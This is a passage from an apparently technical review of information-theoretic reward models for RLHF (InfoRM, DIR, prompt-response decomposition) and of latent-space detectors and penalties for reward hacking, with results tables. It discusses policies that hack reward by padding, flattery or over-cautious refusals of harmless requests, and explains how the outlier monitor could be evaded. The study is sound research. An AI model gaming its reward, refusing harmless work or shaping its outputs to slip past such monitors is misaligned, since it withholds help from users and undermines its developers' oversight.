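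The model can also record the same feature more faintly. Means of 0.5 and −0.5 with a spread of 1 cost only 0.025 per pair, and at 75% they still lower the loss by about 0.04. For very faint signals, each nat spent on the feature yields about (2a − 1)² nats about the label, where a is the share of pairs in which labellers prefer the response that has the feature. The feature is therefore worth recording if

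(2a − 1)² > β

This requires a to be above about 66% at β = 0.1, while 55% is enough at β = 0.01. The calculation is idealised because it assumes a single feature that gives the model information it cannot learn from its other dimensions.

### Predictive features and good ones

Whether a feature passes the threshold depends on how well it predicts the label, not on whether it makes a response good. If labellers choose the bulleted response 70% of the time and the more accurate response 60% of the time, a penalty of 0.1 keeps the bullets and drops the accuracy. Li and colleagues object more generally that InfoRM's objective places no explicit constraint on any biased attribute, so compression alone cannot guarantee that the bias disappears.

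The case for InfoRM is stronger when a spurious feature is redundant. For example, longer answers may win comparisons mainly because they contain more detail. If the latent representation already records the detail, adding length would improve the prediction very little and would still increase the information penalty. But length is easier for a network to detect than useful detail, and mutual information does not measure how hard a feature is to compute. If the model learns length first, adding detail may not improve the prediction enough to justify the larger penalty.

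Random label noise makes the bottleneck stricter for every feature. Flipping 25% of the labels halves 2a − 1, so each nat recorded about a feature gives only a quarter as much information about the label. In the idealised calculation at β = 0.1, a feature must then predict the clean labels about 82% of the time to be worth recording. This removes weak spurious features, along with useful features of the same strength.

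The penalty also doesn't distinguish a general pattern from a detail that occurs in one training pair. A flexible enough model could give the two responses in a wrongly labelled pair means of 1 and −1 and incur the same penalty as it would for a correctly labelled pair. Other parts of the training may therefore contribute to InfoRM's resistance to noise. Miao and colleagues trained their reward models for only one pass through the preference data to prevent overfitting.

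They also cite a theorem that bounds the expected gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. The bound tightens as I(X; S) falls and as the number of training examples rises, but it assumes no distribution shift.

### Results with a gold model

Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM in a simulation like that of Coste and colleagues. The gold model came from Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, and the policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The proxies were Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million or 1.4 billion parameters.

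All the training data came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and preferences for simulating human feedback. The SFT model generated two responses to each of 20,000 instructions, and the gold model ranked them. Miao and colleagues trained proxies on these pairs, once with the gold model's labels and once with 25% of them flipped. They then trained policies with PPO on another 20,000 instructions.

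With a standard 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores rose until the end of training, whether the labels were clean or noisy. But training lasted only about 1,250 steps (one pass over 20,000 instructions in batches of 16), compared with 10,000 in Coste and colleagues' extended run, so InfoRM's gold score might have fallen with more training.

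In a comparison with noisy labels and all three proxy sizes, adding the bottleneck also improved the final gold score more than enlarging the proxy did. InfoRM improved with size too, so a developer could combine the bottleneck with a larger proxy.

Miao and colleagues tested proxy reward models on unfamiliar prompts by training them on AlpacaFarm, then running reinforcement learning on instructions from Flan, a collection of language tasks. The final gold score remained fairly stable with InfoRM but fell considerably with a standard reward model. The gold model was also trained only on AlpacaFarm, so its scores on Flan responses may be less reliable.

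The last simulation compared InfoRM with a standard reward model under a range of KL penalties, using noisy labels and the largest proxy. Raising the penalty coefficient to 0.001 reduced over-optimisation and improved the final gold score. Higher values restricted the policy too much and lowered the score. InfoRM did better than the standard reward model at every setting, so a badly tuned penalty does not explain its advantage.

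As in the tests of WARM, one model both labelled the training data and judged the results, so these simulations do not test the effect of systematic mistakes by labellers. The results would therefore not show the bottleneck's most serious weakness, which is that it keeps spurious features when labellers reliably favour them.

### Results with human preferences

Miao and colleagues also trained reward models on Anthropic's public datasets of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the extended version of their work, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compared standard reward models with InfoRM on four open language models. They measured accuracy on two familiar test sets from Anthropic's data and four unfamiliar benchmarks. The table gives InfoRM's average advantage in percentage points, calculated from their results:

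| Base model | Familiar test sets | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | +0.25 | +3.46 |
| Llama 3, 8B | +1.33 | +1.75 |
| Mistral, 7B | −0.15 | +1.45 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | −0.35 | +1.25 |

InfoRM was more accurate on all four unfamiliar benchmarks with every base model. Filtering out incidental details would be expected to have this effect, since such details help less when the data change. But the largest gain came with the oldest model, and much of it was on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose from 40.6% to 46.9%. With Qwen2.5, the gain on that benchmark was only 0.6 points, possibly because better base models leave less for the bottleneck to correct.

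InfoRM did not prevent all over-optimisation in reinforcement learning either. Miao and colleagues tracked how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to those of the SFT model. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM prevented the late decline that occurred with a standard reward model. On harmlessness prompts, the policy still declined somewhat late in training. This may be because refusals often win harmlessness comparisons. Refusal would then predict the labels well enough to pass through the bottleneck, and the policy could learn to refuse too much. To address the remaining decline, Miao and colleagues added a penalty on responses with unusual latent representations.

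### Does it remove length?

Miao and colleagues use response length as their main example of irrelevant information. In the 2024 experiments, policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model, across a dozen sets of prompts. The result was the same with Llama 2 on two sets of prompts in the 2025 extension.

Shorter responses are useful, but they are only indirect evidence about what the latent representation contains. Any method that delays over-optimisation would probably shorten responses, because padding is a common way to exploit a reward model. A more direct test would be to train a second model to predict a response's length from its latent representation, or to add irrelevant text to a response and measure how much its score changes.

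Li and colleagues ran a test of this second kind with flattery. They took a dataset of preferences and added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to the beginning of some responses. In the hardest version, they altered 80% of the data, with the sentence in the preferred response 70% of the time and in the rejected one otherwise. They then tested each reward model on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the sentence added to the response that should lose:

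| Reward model | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy with added flattery | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.4% | 79.7% | 6.7 |
| InfoRM | 86.4% | 84.0% | 2.4 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 87.2% | 86.2% | 1.0 |

InfoRM was more accurate than the standard reward model on the flattering pairs in all nine versions of the test, which varied how common the sentence was and how often it accompanied the preferred response. This is better evidence for the filter than the evidence from response length, because Li and colleagues knew which feature was spurious and were testing InfoRM as a rival to their own method. The remaining drop in accuracy also supports their objection, since it shows that a bottleneck can weaken a predictive spurious feature without removing it.

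### Choosing the charge and the size

InfoRM has two settings that a standard reward model lacks: the penalty weight β and the number of latent dimensions. Miao and colleagues tried β values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and 32, 64 and 128 dimensions. They compared the resulting policies by how often GPT-4 preferred their responses to the SFT model's on harmlessness prompts. The best settings were β = 0.1 and 128 dimensions.

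Both are the largest values they tried, so the best values may be higher. This matters little for the number of dimensions, since an unused dimension adds no penalty and the penalty still limits the total information. It matters more for β. In the idealised calculation, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the threshold for a useful feature from 66% to about 72%. The best β probably also depends on how noisy the labels are, because the same penalty removes more information when there is more noise.

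A developer cannot choose β from accuracy on familiar comparisons alone, because a standard reward model does about as well on them. Miao and colleagues suggest checking how far the policy's responses move from the SFT model's in the latent space. In their experiments, the responses moved least at the settings that gave the best policy.

### Penalising a named bias

Li and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, replaced general compression with a charge for one specified bias. Their method, DIR (debiasing via information optimisation for reward models), maximises

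I(prediction; responses) − λ I(prediction; b)

where the prediction is which response the reward model prefers, and b is the bias. For length, b records only which response is longer. InfoRM charges for all information about the responses, while DIR charges only for information about b. A developer must therefore know what the bias is and be able to label it.

DIR estimates the second term with a small classifier trained to predict b from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. The penalty compares the log-probability that the classifier gives to the true value of b with the average log-probability it gives to values from other pairs. If the representations contain no information about the bias, the two are equal and the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that its representations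 contain less information about b. The penalty depends on a good classifier, because a poor one could miss a bias that the representations still contain.

DIR reduced the correlation between score and length on a benchmark from 0.533 for a standard reward model to 0.468. That was the lowest value among the methods Li and colleagues compared, but much of the correlation remained. The standard reward model tended to score longer responses higher even though the preferred responses in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens compared with 707, including the prompt).

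The method worked better on formatting. Li and colleagues added a small number of training pairs that differed only in bold text or a list, with the formatted response always labelled as the better one. A standard reward model then scored bold text higher in 89.0% of test comparisons, and DIR did so in 51.2%, close to the ideal of 50%. For lists, the figures were 92.5% and 52.0%.

Li and colleagues also trained policies on reward models corrected for length and tested them on nine benchmarks. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the DIR policy averaged 66.2% and the InfoRM policy 62.8%. Most of this gap came from TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, where they scored 55.9% and 30.6% respectively. On the other eight benchmarks, DIR led by about 0.7 points on average. With a less heavily trained starting model, DIR's overall lead was about four points and was spread over more of the benchmarks.

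Developers can penalise several biases by adding a classifier for each, but the penalties can interfere with one another. In a version of the flattery test with 40% of the data altered, DIR was 88.6% accurate on flattering pairs when it penalised flattery alone. Adding a length penalty lowered this to 84.4%, below InfoRM's 87.2%. With 80% altered, DIR with both penalties was slightly more accurate than InfoRM, at 85.1% compared with 84.0%. InfoRM may therefore be the better choice when developers cannot list the biases in advance, and DIR when one bias clearly dominates.

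### Separating the prompt from the response

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, address a different mistake, in which a reward model mostly ignores the prompt. They replaced the prompts in a strong reward model's training pairs with random ones. The score gaps between responses stayed centred near their original values, even though a good answer to one question is usually a bad answer to another.

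Their method splits the score gap between two responses into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the responses, and a prompt-related part. Mutual information defines the split. The preferences implied by the prompt-related part must share no information with those that the reward model would express without knowing the prompt. In practice, this means finding a prompt-free gap Δ that satisfies

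average of σ( score gap − Δ ) = ½

where the average runs over prompts that could plausibly have led to the two responses. Suppose there are two equally plausible prompts, with score gaps of 3 and 1. The prompt-free gap is 2, which leaves +1 for the first prompt and −1 for the second. The reward model favours the same response in both cases, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

Mao and colleagues train first on pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap and return pairs with a large one to the pool for later. They report better accuracy on new data and better policies than with strong baselines. Unlike InfoRM, the method adds no noise or latent representation and leaves the reward model's architecture unchanged. It could also reduce a preference for length even when length predicts the labels well, because length depends only on the response. But the same is true of clear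 writing, so the reward model may learn some legitimate qualities more slowly.

### Other uses of information

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides a reward model's internal representation into two parts. One holds causal factors, meant to be sufficient for predicting the reward, and the other holds attributes such as length and flattery. The score depends only on the causal part. During training, a second scoring layer tries to predict the reward from the other part, and reversed gradients discourage that part from containing information useful for that prediction. InfoRM instead uses a single representation and limits the total information in it.

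*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) is an information-theoretic method that does not rely on compression. It builds a reward model from the internal states of a frozen language model, combining the state at the end of the response with a summary of the states across the response's tokens. The paper proves that the combination holds at least as much information about the label as either part alone. This does not contradict the case for InfoRM, because the proof concerns the information available in principle, while InfoRM is meant to stop a model trained on limited data from relying on the wrong information.

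*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses mutual information to produce rewards for individual reasoning steps. The method estimates each step's contribution using deliberately difficult wrong answers, and averages the estimates over several wordings of the prompt because they are sensitive to phrasing. InfoRM instead uses mutual information to restrict what a reward model can learn from human preferences.

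## Detecting and penalising hacked outputs with the bottleneck

InfoRM's latent representation can also help developers notice reward hacking as it happens. In 2024, Miao and colleagues found that when a policy begins to hack its reward, many of its responses lie far from the SFT model's responses in the latent space. They first used this distance as a warning signal, and in 2025 they used it to penalise the policy.

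### Where hacked responses land

To test the link, Miao and colleagues had to decide which responses were hacks. They showed GPT-4 each prompt and response and asked whether the response had any of three faults:

- Redundancy: it severely repeats the same content.
- Over-caution: it refuses a harmless request because of exaggerated safety concerns.
- Deviation: much of it is irrelevant to the request.

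They then plotted InfoRM's latent representations of responses from the SFT model and the trained policy using t-SNE, a method that draws similar points close together in two dimensions. Most of the responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacks lay far from the SFT responses, while the policy's other responses overlapped with the SFT responses. The 2024 experiments used Vicuna-7B and 16 sets of prompts. In 2025, Miao and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on 15 sets of prompts.

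Many of these hacks came from policies trained on a standard reward model, and InfoRM was used only to measure the responses. A developer could therefore use InfoRM to monitor training against a different reward model.

Miao and colleagues did not find the same pattern in standard reward models, where responses were more scattered and outliers were often not hacks. They attribute the difference to compression, which leaves InfoRM with a compact space organised around human preference. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than for the pattern itself because it comes from t-SNE plots, which distort the distances between groups. A standard 7-billion-parameter reward model also represents each response with thousands of numbers, compared with InfoRM's 128, so compression of any kind might explain some of the difference.

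The three criteria also limit the finding because they describe only faults that are easy to see in the text. A confident false claim or a flattering answer would meet none of them, so the experiments do not show where such hacks would fall in the bottleneck's latent space.

### The Cluster Separation Index

The 2024 warning signal is the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). Miao and colleagues calculate it in three steps:

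1. Group the policy's responses in the latent space with DBSCAN, an algorithm that forms clusters from densely packed points, and find the centre of each cluster.
2. Measure the straight-line distance d from each centre to the nearest SFT response.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

CSI = n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ + … + nₖdₖ

Suppose 900 responses form a cluster whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest SFT response, and another 100 form a cluster whose centre is 8 away. The index is (900 × 0.5) + (100 × 8) = 1,250, and the distant tenth of the responses contributes almost two-thirds of it. In training with a standard reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. With InfoRM, it remained much lower.

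No particular value of the index indicates hacking, because the index grows with the number of responses and depends on the scale of the latent space. It can also miss scattered outliers, because DBSCAN labels isolated points as noise and the published pseudocode treats all noise points as one cluster. If these points lie on opposite sides of the SFT responses, the cluster's centre could fall among those responses and add little to the index.

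The early-stopping rule uses changes in the index instead of its value. At each evaluation, the developer divides the latest change by the average of all earlier changes and stops training if the ratio exceeds 10. If the index has changed by 40 on average and then jumps by 500, the ratio is 12.5 and training stops. But if the index rises by 100 at every evaluation, the ratio stays at 1 however far the policy moves, so the rule misses a gradual collapse.

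Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the index lags somewhat and requires the policy to answer a set of test prompts. By the time the index jumps, many responses are already outliers, so a developer would probably want to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### Mahalanobis distance and the outlier test

In 2025, Miao and colleagues replaced the index with a distance that they can calculate for each response separately. The Mahalanobis distance of a response with latent representation s is

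D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

where μ is the mean of the SFT responses' representations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. When the dimensions are uncorrelated, the formula divides each deviation from the mean by that dimension's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root.

Suppose SFT responses have a standard deviation of 2 on one dimension and 0.5 on another. A response two units from the mean on the first dimension has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, while one two units away on the second has a distance of 4. The straight-line distance is 2 for both. In a comparison using Llama 2, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones, but straight-line and cosine distance did not.

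If the SFT representations follow a multivariate normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. Miao and colleagues flag a response if the probability p of a distance at least as large as the response's is below 0.01. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses that they flag.

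With 128 dimensions, the squared distance of SFT responses from the mean averages 128, with a standard deviation of 16, and the cut-off is about 168. A typical SFT response is therefore at a distance of about 11.3, and the cut-off is at about 13.0. The test flags a response that is only 15% further from the mean than a typical one.

The test would also flag about 1% of normal SFT responses. These false alarms matter most when hacks are rare. If 1% of a policy's responses are hacks and the test catches all of them, about half of the responses it flags will be false alarms. A MOP of 20% or 50% is much harder to explain by chance, but it shows only that the responses have changed, not that they have become worse.

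The true false-alarm rate could be higher than 1%. Before running the test, Miao and colleagues discard the SFT responses furthest from the centre to make the distribution closer to normal. This understates how much SFT responses vary, so the test may flag more of them. They also apply a further mapping to the representations that makes hacked responses stand out more. Developers can still compare MOP between training runs if they measure it the same way in each.

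With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as outliers appeared. Miao and colleagues also used MOP to decide when to stop training. On two sets of prompts with Llama 2, stopping early greatly improved the policy trained on a standard reward model, which then outperformed one trained with a KL penalty. Researchers already watch KL divergence during training because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). MOP could supplement KL divergence by measuring changes in the information a reward model uses to predict preference.

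### Turning distance into a penalty

Information bottleneck latent regularisation (IBL) subtracts the Mahalanobis distance from the reward:

reward = r(x, y) − γ D(s)

The coefficient γ scales the penalty for distance, and 0.1 worked best in Miao and colleagues' tests. At that value, the penalty is 1.13 points for a typical SFT response, 1.30 for a response at the outlier cut-off, and 2.26 for one at twice the typical distance. The penalty therefore hardly distinguishes typical responses from slightly unusual ones and acts mainly on extreme outliers.

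The penalty is zero only at the exact mean, where almost no SFT response lies in 128 dimensions. In principle, a policy could gain up to 1.13 points by making its responses more average than the SFT model's own, which might make them blander.

A KL penalty is calculated from the probabilities of individual tokens, so it can rise when the policy expresses an SFT answer in different words, even if the answer is just as good. The IBL penalty does not change with the wording if the latent representation stays the same. Miao and colleagues argue that this gives the policy more freedom to improve. IBL also adds little computation because InfoRM already computes the representation, while a KL penalty requires running the SFT model on each response as well.

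The KL penalty compares a response with what the SFT model would likely write for the same prompt, but IBL compares it with pooled SFT responses to all prompts. A policy that gave similar, ordinary-looking answers to many prompts might therefore receive only a small IBL penalty, even if the SFT model's answers were far more varied.

### The link to pessimistic reinforcement learning

Miao and colleagues claim that IBL is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which assumes the lowest reward consistent with the data. This assumption discourages a policy from producing responses whose true reward is uncertain.

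Their proof assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the latent dimensions, r = θᵀs. The preference data do not determine the weights θ exactly, but they confine them to a region around the best estimate θ̂. The lowest score that any weights in this region give a response is

θ̂ᵀs − √B · √( sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s )

where B depends on how uncertain the weights are. The second term is a Mahalanobis distance measured from zero. Replacing zero with the SFT mean gives the IBL penalty.

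Several of the proof's conditions do not hold in the experiments:

- InfoRM converts the representation into a score with a small neural network, not a weighted sum.
- The proof treats the preference data as independent samples from the SFT model. The actual data came from Anthropic's datasets, while the SFT models learned from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.
- Miao and colleagues choose the SFT mean as the reference point because it seems more suitable. It does not follow from the worst-case calculation.
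- The proof finds the worst weights for each response separately, although one set of weights must score all of them. This is generally more pessimistic than the objective it starts from.

The proof is therefore a reason to expect a penalty of this form to help, but it does not show that the trained system is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning. This kind of pessimism also addresses only uncertainty. If the data consistently reward a bad habit, the weights will be wrong even though there is little uncertainty in their estimates.

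*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a more direct approach, training the reward model itself to be pessimistic. After ordinary preference training, a second stage lowers the scores of responses that a policy selects by rejection sampling, which works much like best-of-N. This is meant to let a policy optimise the reward model without a KL penalty.

### What the penalty adds to InfoRM

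Miao and colleagues trained policies on InfoRM with no penalty, with a KL penalty and with IBL, and had GPT-4 compare their responses. The table shows IBL's lead over each alternative, calculated as its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses:

| Base model | Over no penalty: helpfulness | Over no penalty: harmlessness | Over KL penalty: helpfulness | Over KL penalty: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
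| Llama 2, 7B | 4.0 | 22.9 | 44.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 5.0 | 25.7 | 45.6 | 6.0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 12.1 | 21.7 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 3.4 | 15.2 | 34.2 | 4.1 |

IBL added little to InfoRM on helpfulness prompts. With Llama 2, for example, it won 28.2% of comparisons, lost 24.2% and tied the rest. It helped much more on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still over-optimised somewhat. When Miao and colleagues reduced the risk of hacking by training on twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, IBL's lead over InfoRM alone on harmlessness fell to 8.7 points. We would expect this if the gain comes from suppressing hacks.

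The comparison with the KL penalty shows the opposite pattern, with IBL's lead large on helpfulness and small on harmlessness. This suggests that the KL penalty suppressed hacks nearly as well as IBL but held back useful changes on helpfulness prompts. IBL's main advantage over the KL penalty may therefore be that a single setting suits both kinds of prompt.

Policies trained with IBL had a low MOP throughout training, but this is weak evidence that they hacked less. IBL penalises the same distance that MOP measures, so MOP would stay low even if the policy had only learned to hack in ways that keep its latent representations close to the SFT mean. For the same reason, MOP alone cannot show which value of γ is best. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence because they do not depend on the latent space.

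### Distance is not the same as badness

Successful training should change a policy's responses. If an SFT model often answers dangerous requests, a policy that learns to refuse them may move away from the SFT responses because it has improved. But a policy that pads its answers may stay close to the SFT responses if the SFT model is already wordy.

A simplified calculation shows how both errors can occur. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 128 latent dimensions, as in the pessimism proof, and a response is typical of the SFT model in every way except its score. If its score is k standard deviations above the SFT average, its squared distance is about 127 + k². If k is 7, the squared distance is 176, and the test flags the response even if it is excellent. If k is 5, the squared distance is 152, and the response passes even if the whole increase comes from a hack.

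The penalty would hardly discourage that second response. Its distance is about 12.3, compared with 11.3 for a typical response, so its penalty is only 0.1 points larger at γ = 0.1. If one standard deviation of the SFT scores equals one point, the hack raises the reward by five points. IBL is more effective against hacks that move a response a long way in the latent space for a small increase in score. The hacks that GPT-4 identified lay far from the SFT responses, which may explain why the penalty worked in the experiments.

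InfoRM can also miss hacking when the policy is trained against a different reward model. If InfoRM has learned to ignore a feature such as formatting, the policy could exploit the other model's higher scores for that feature without moving far in InfoRM's latent space.

KL divergence has a similar weakness. Dai and colleagues found that a KL penalty could fail to prevent over-optimisation even when the policy was fairly close to its starting point, while their method avoided it at greater distances. They concluded that the region within a given KL distance does not match the region where the reward model is reliable. This supports replacing KL with a better measure, but the latent distance needs the same test, preferably with hacks that do not fit the three criteria given to GPT-4.

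All the evidence above for the outlier pattern and for IBL comes from InfoRM's developers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* independently tested InfoRM as a reward model and found that it failed seriously in maths. Before reinforcement learning, the policy answered 66.9% of familiar problems and 80.0% of unfamiliar ones correctly. After training on InfoRM, it answered only 48.0% and 49.9% correctly, and its accuracy diverged sharply from the predicted reward. Training on a standard reward model instead raised accuracy slightly, to 67.8% and 83.1%. The baseline reward models tended to score longer solutions lower, which may have contributed to the failure.

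InfoRM did better in dialogue. On familiar prompts, its policy lost 45.5% of comparisons with a policy trained by the paper's own method, while the standard reward model's policy lost 54.8%. The maths failure would be a good test for the detector, because accuracy shows when the policy gets worse, but the experiment did not include IBL or the outlier test, so it is unknown whether either would have caught the collapse.

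## Weight averaging, the bottleneck and ensembles compared directly

Miao and colleagues compared InfoRM with WARM and an ensemble in 2024, and again in 2025 in a larger test on four base models. InfoRM did best both times. WARM did about as well as the ensemble in 2024 but clearly worse in 2025, and the 2025 result also conflicts with what WARM's developers found.

### The 2024 comparison

For the dialogue tests, Miao and colleagues started every policy from Vicuna-7B and trained it with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. For a separate summarisation test, they used Reddit posts, as Ramé and colleagues had for WARM. GPT-4 chose between the responses of two policies, seeing each pair twice, once in each order. People had labelled the dialogue preferences, whereas in the WARM experiments the judge had also been the labeller.

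The table gives the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won, tied and lost. The ensemble used the UWO rule, which takes the mean score and subtracts a penalty for disagreement.

| Test set | InfoRM against WARM | InfoRM against the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 41.1 / 33.4 / 25.5 | 43.1 / 33.1 / 23.8 |
| Harmlessness | 49.3 / 38.5 / 12.2 | 49.3 / 34.8 / 15.9 |
| AlpacaFarm | 30.3 / 40.5 / 29.2 | 37.3 / 37.8 / 24.9 |
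| Reddit summaries | 63.1 / 18.6 / 18.3 | 61.4 / 28.1 / 10.5 |

InfoRM's lead over WARM (its wins minus its losses) ranged from 44.8 points on summaries to only 1.1 on AlpacaFarm. The small lead on AlpacaFarm weakens the case for the bottleneck, because a reward model that ignores incidental details should have helped most there. AlpacaFarm was the only test set whose prompts came from a different source than the training prompts.

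WARM and the ensemble were not compared directly. InfoRM's lead over WARM was smaller than its lead over the ensemble on every test set except harmlessness, which suggests that WARM was level with the ensemble or slightly better. This ranking is indirect, and two methods that do equally well against a third may not do equally well against each other.

All three defences probably improved on ordinary training. On helpfulness prompts, the policy trained with InfoRM beat the policy trained on a standard reward model without a KL penalty by 42.5 points, and beat the SFT model by about as much (41.0). PPO against the standard reward model had therefore gained almost nothing over the SFT model by the end of training.

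The margins also depend on tuning. Miao and colleagues tried WARM at three learning rates and reported the best one in the main comparison. On AlpacaFarm, InfoRM led by only 1.1 points at WARM's best rate, but by 19.4 at a rate five times lower and 27.2 at a rate twice as high.

### Combining InfoRM with the other methods

A developer does not have to choose only one of these methods. Several bottleneck reward models can form an ensemble, or a developer can average their weights. Miao and colleagues tested both combinations against the corresponding method without the bottleneck. The table shows leads in percentage points, calculated from their results:

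| Test set | InfoRM over ensemble | InfoRM + ensemble over ensemble | InfoRM over WARM | InfoRM + WARM over WARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 19.3 | 33.1 | 15.6 | 30.4 |
| Harmlessness | 33.4 | 40.1 | 37.1 | 60.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | 12.4 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Reddit summaries | 50.9 | 56.7 | 44.8 | 49.0 |

Combining InfoRM with either an ensemble or WARM gave a larger lead than InfoRM alone on every test set. The lead grew by an average of 8.6 points with the ensemble and 14.4 with WARM. The combination with WARM also takes less compute to use than the one with the ensemble, because it still produces a single reward model.

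The methods plausibly complement each other, because averaging reduces errors that differ between training runs, while the bottleneck makes each run less likely to use weakly predictive details. But the evidence is again indirect, because the table does not directly compare either combination with InfoRM alone.

Averaging bottleneck models could fail if the new layers that InfoRM adds on top of the language model start from different random values in each run. The runs could then use the latent dimensions differently, and their average might be useless, as in the earlier example of two networks with their units in opposite orders. Starting every run from the same partly trained layers, as WARM does with its scoring layer, should reduce this risk.

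### The 2025 comparison

In 2025, Miao and colleagues tested four base models and added the other two ensemble rules, the mean and WCO (which takes the lowest score). They also added PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful and adversarial prompts. GPT-4 was again the judge. Each cell shows the percentage of comparisons InfoRM won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Base model | Test set | Mean | WCO | UWO | WARM |
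|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | Helpfulness | 49.2 / 15.3 | 44.0 / 17.7 | 48.7 / 15.6 | 61.1 / 12.3 |
| | Harmlessness | 54.3 / 11.8 | 49.1 / 16.3 | 53.6 / 13.1 | 56.5 / 10.9 |
| | AlpacaFarm | 43.2 / 21.2 | 37.5 / 23.8 | 40.3 / 23.6 | 48.3 / 18.0 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 57.9 / 10.4 | 50.8 / 15.4 | 54.2 / 13.2 | 59.8 / 10.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B | Helpfulness | 37.3 / 21.3 | 36.1 / 21.6 | 37.5 / 20.4 | 46.8 / 19.7 |
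| | Harmlessness | 52.7 / 11.7 | 49.4 / 12.9 | 53.6 / 11.3 | 56.1 / 9.7 |
| | AlpacaFarm | 39.6 / 18.4 | 37.5 / 19.9 | 43.8 / 17.7 | 53.2 / 15.6 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 60.6 / 10.3 | 56.9 / 10.4 | 63.1 / 9.8 | 65.9 / 9.4 |
| Mistral, 7B | Helpfulness | 40.3 / 20.2 | 55.5 / 16.0 | 49.7 / 19.6 | 59.8 / 14.9 |
| | Harmlessness | 45.6 / 28.1 | 56.8 / 20.1 | 52.7 / 21.4 | 59.3 / 18.1 |
| | AlpacaFarm | 38.8 / 20.8 | 51.7 / 18.2 | 46.5 / 19.5 | 56.0 / 15.3 |
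| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 50.5 / 23.8 | 57.6 / 20.1 | 54.0 / 22.9 | 61.6 / 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Helpfulness | 34.8 / 22.0 | 46.2 / 17.6 | 44.9 / 19.6 | 58.2 / 15.1 |
| | Harmlessness | 49.6 / 19.9 | 53.1 / 17.4 | 53.2 / 16.7 | 57.8 / 14.3 |
| | AlpacaFarm | 33.2 / 24.3 | 42.6 / 20.2 | 42.1 / 20.4 | 51.1 / 16.2 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 52.7 / 17.2 | 55.4 / 16.8 | 55.9 / 15.7 | 61.9 / 14.4 |

InfoRM won more often than it lost in every cell. In all 16 rows, it led WARM by more than it led any of the three ensembles, so WARM now ranked below all of them. In three rows, InfoRM led WARM by more than it led a standard reward model. On Llama 2 helpfulness prompts, for example, it led WARM by 48.8 points and the standard model by 44.6.

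The best ensemble rule depended on the base model. On all four test sets, InfoRM's lead was smallest over WCO with both Llama models, and smallest over the mean with Mistral and Qwen2.5. Differences in reward-model strength are a likely reason the two 2023 ensemble studies disagreed, but they do not obviously explain the 2025 pattern, because the four standard reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons, between 73.4% and 74.7%.

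### Why WARM's ranking changed

One known difference between the two comparisons is the mix of prompts used for policy training. In 2025, Miao and colleagues reported the 2024 figures again, attributing them to a mix of two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt. Their new experiments used roughly equal numbers of each, which made hacking more likely.

The change in mix could explain why InfoRM's leads grew in general, but it explains the WARM result less convincingly. With Llama 2 on helpfulness prompts, InfoRM's lead over WARM more than tripled, from 15.6 points to 48.8, and its lead over the UWO ensemble rose from 19.3 to 33.1. Its lead over a standard reward model, which has no defence against hacking, rose only from 42.5 to 44.6, but should also have grown substantially if more hacking were the whole explanation.

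The WARM reward models may have differed between the two experiments. In their description of the training set-up, Miao and colleagues do not state how many models they averaged, how much the training settings varied, whether the runs shared a scoring layer or how large the ensembles were. WARM beat the standard reward model in an indirect comparison on harmlessness prompts, by about 10 points with Llama 2, so averaging is unlikely to have failed completely.

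Tuning could have contributed, but the learning rate alone probably does not explain the change. At the worst of the three rates tried in 2024, InfoRM led WARM by 32.5 points on helpfulness prompts, well below its 48.8-point lead in 2025. Chance may also have contributed, since reinforcement learning runs vary and the tables have no margins of error. The two papers do not contain enough information to decide between these explanations.

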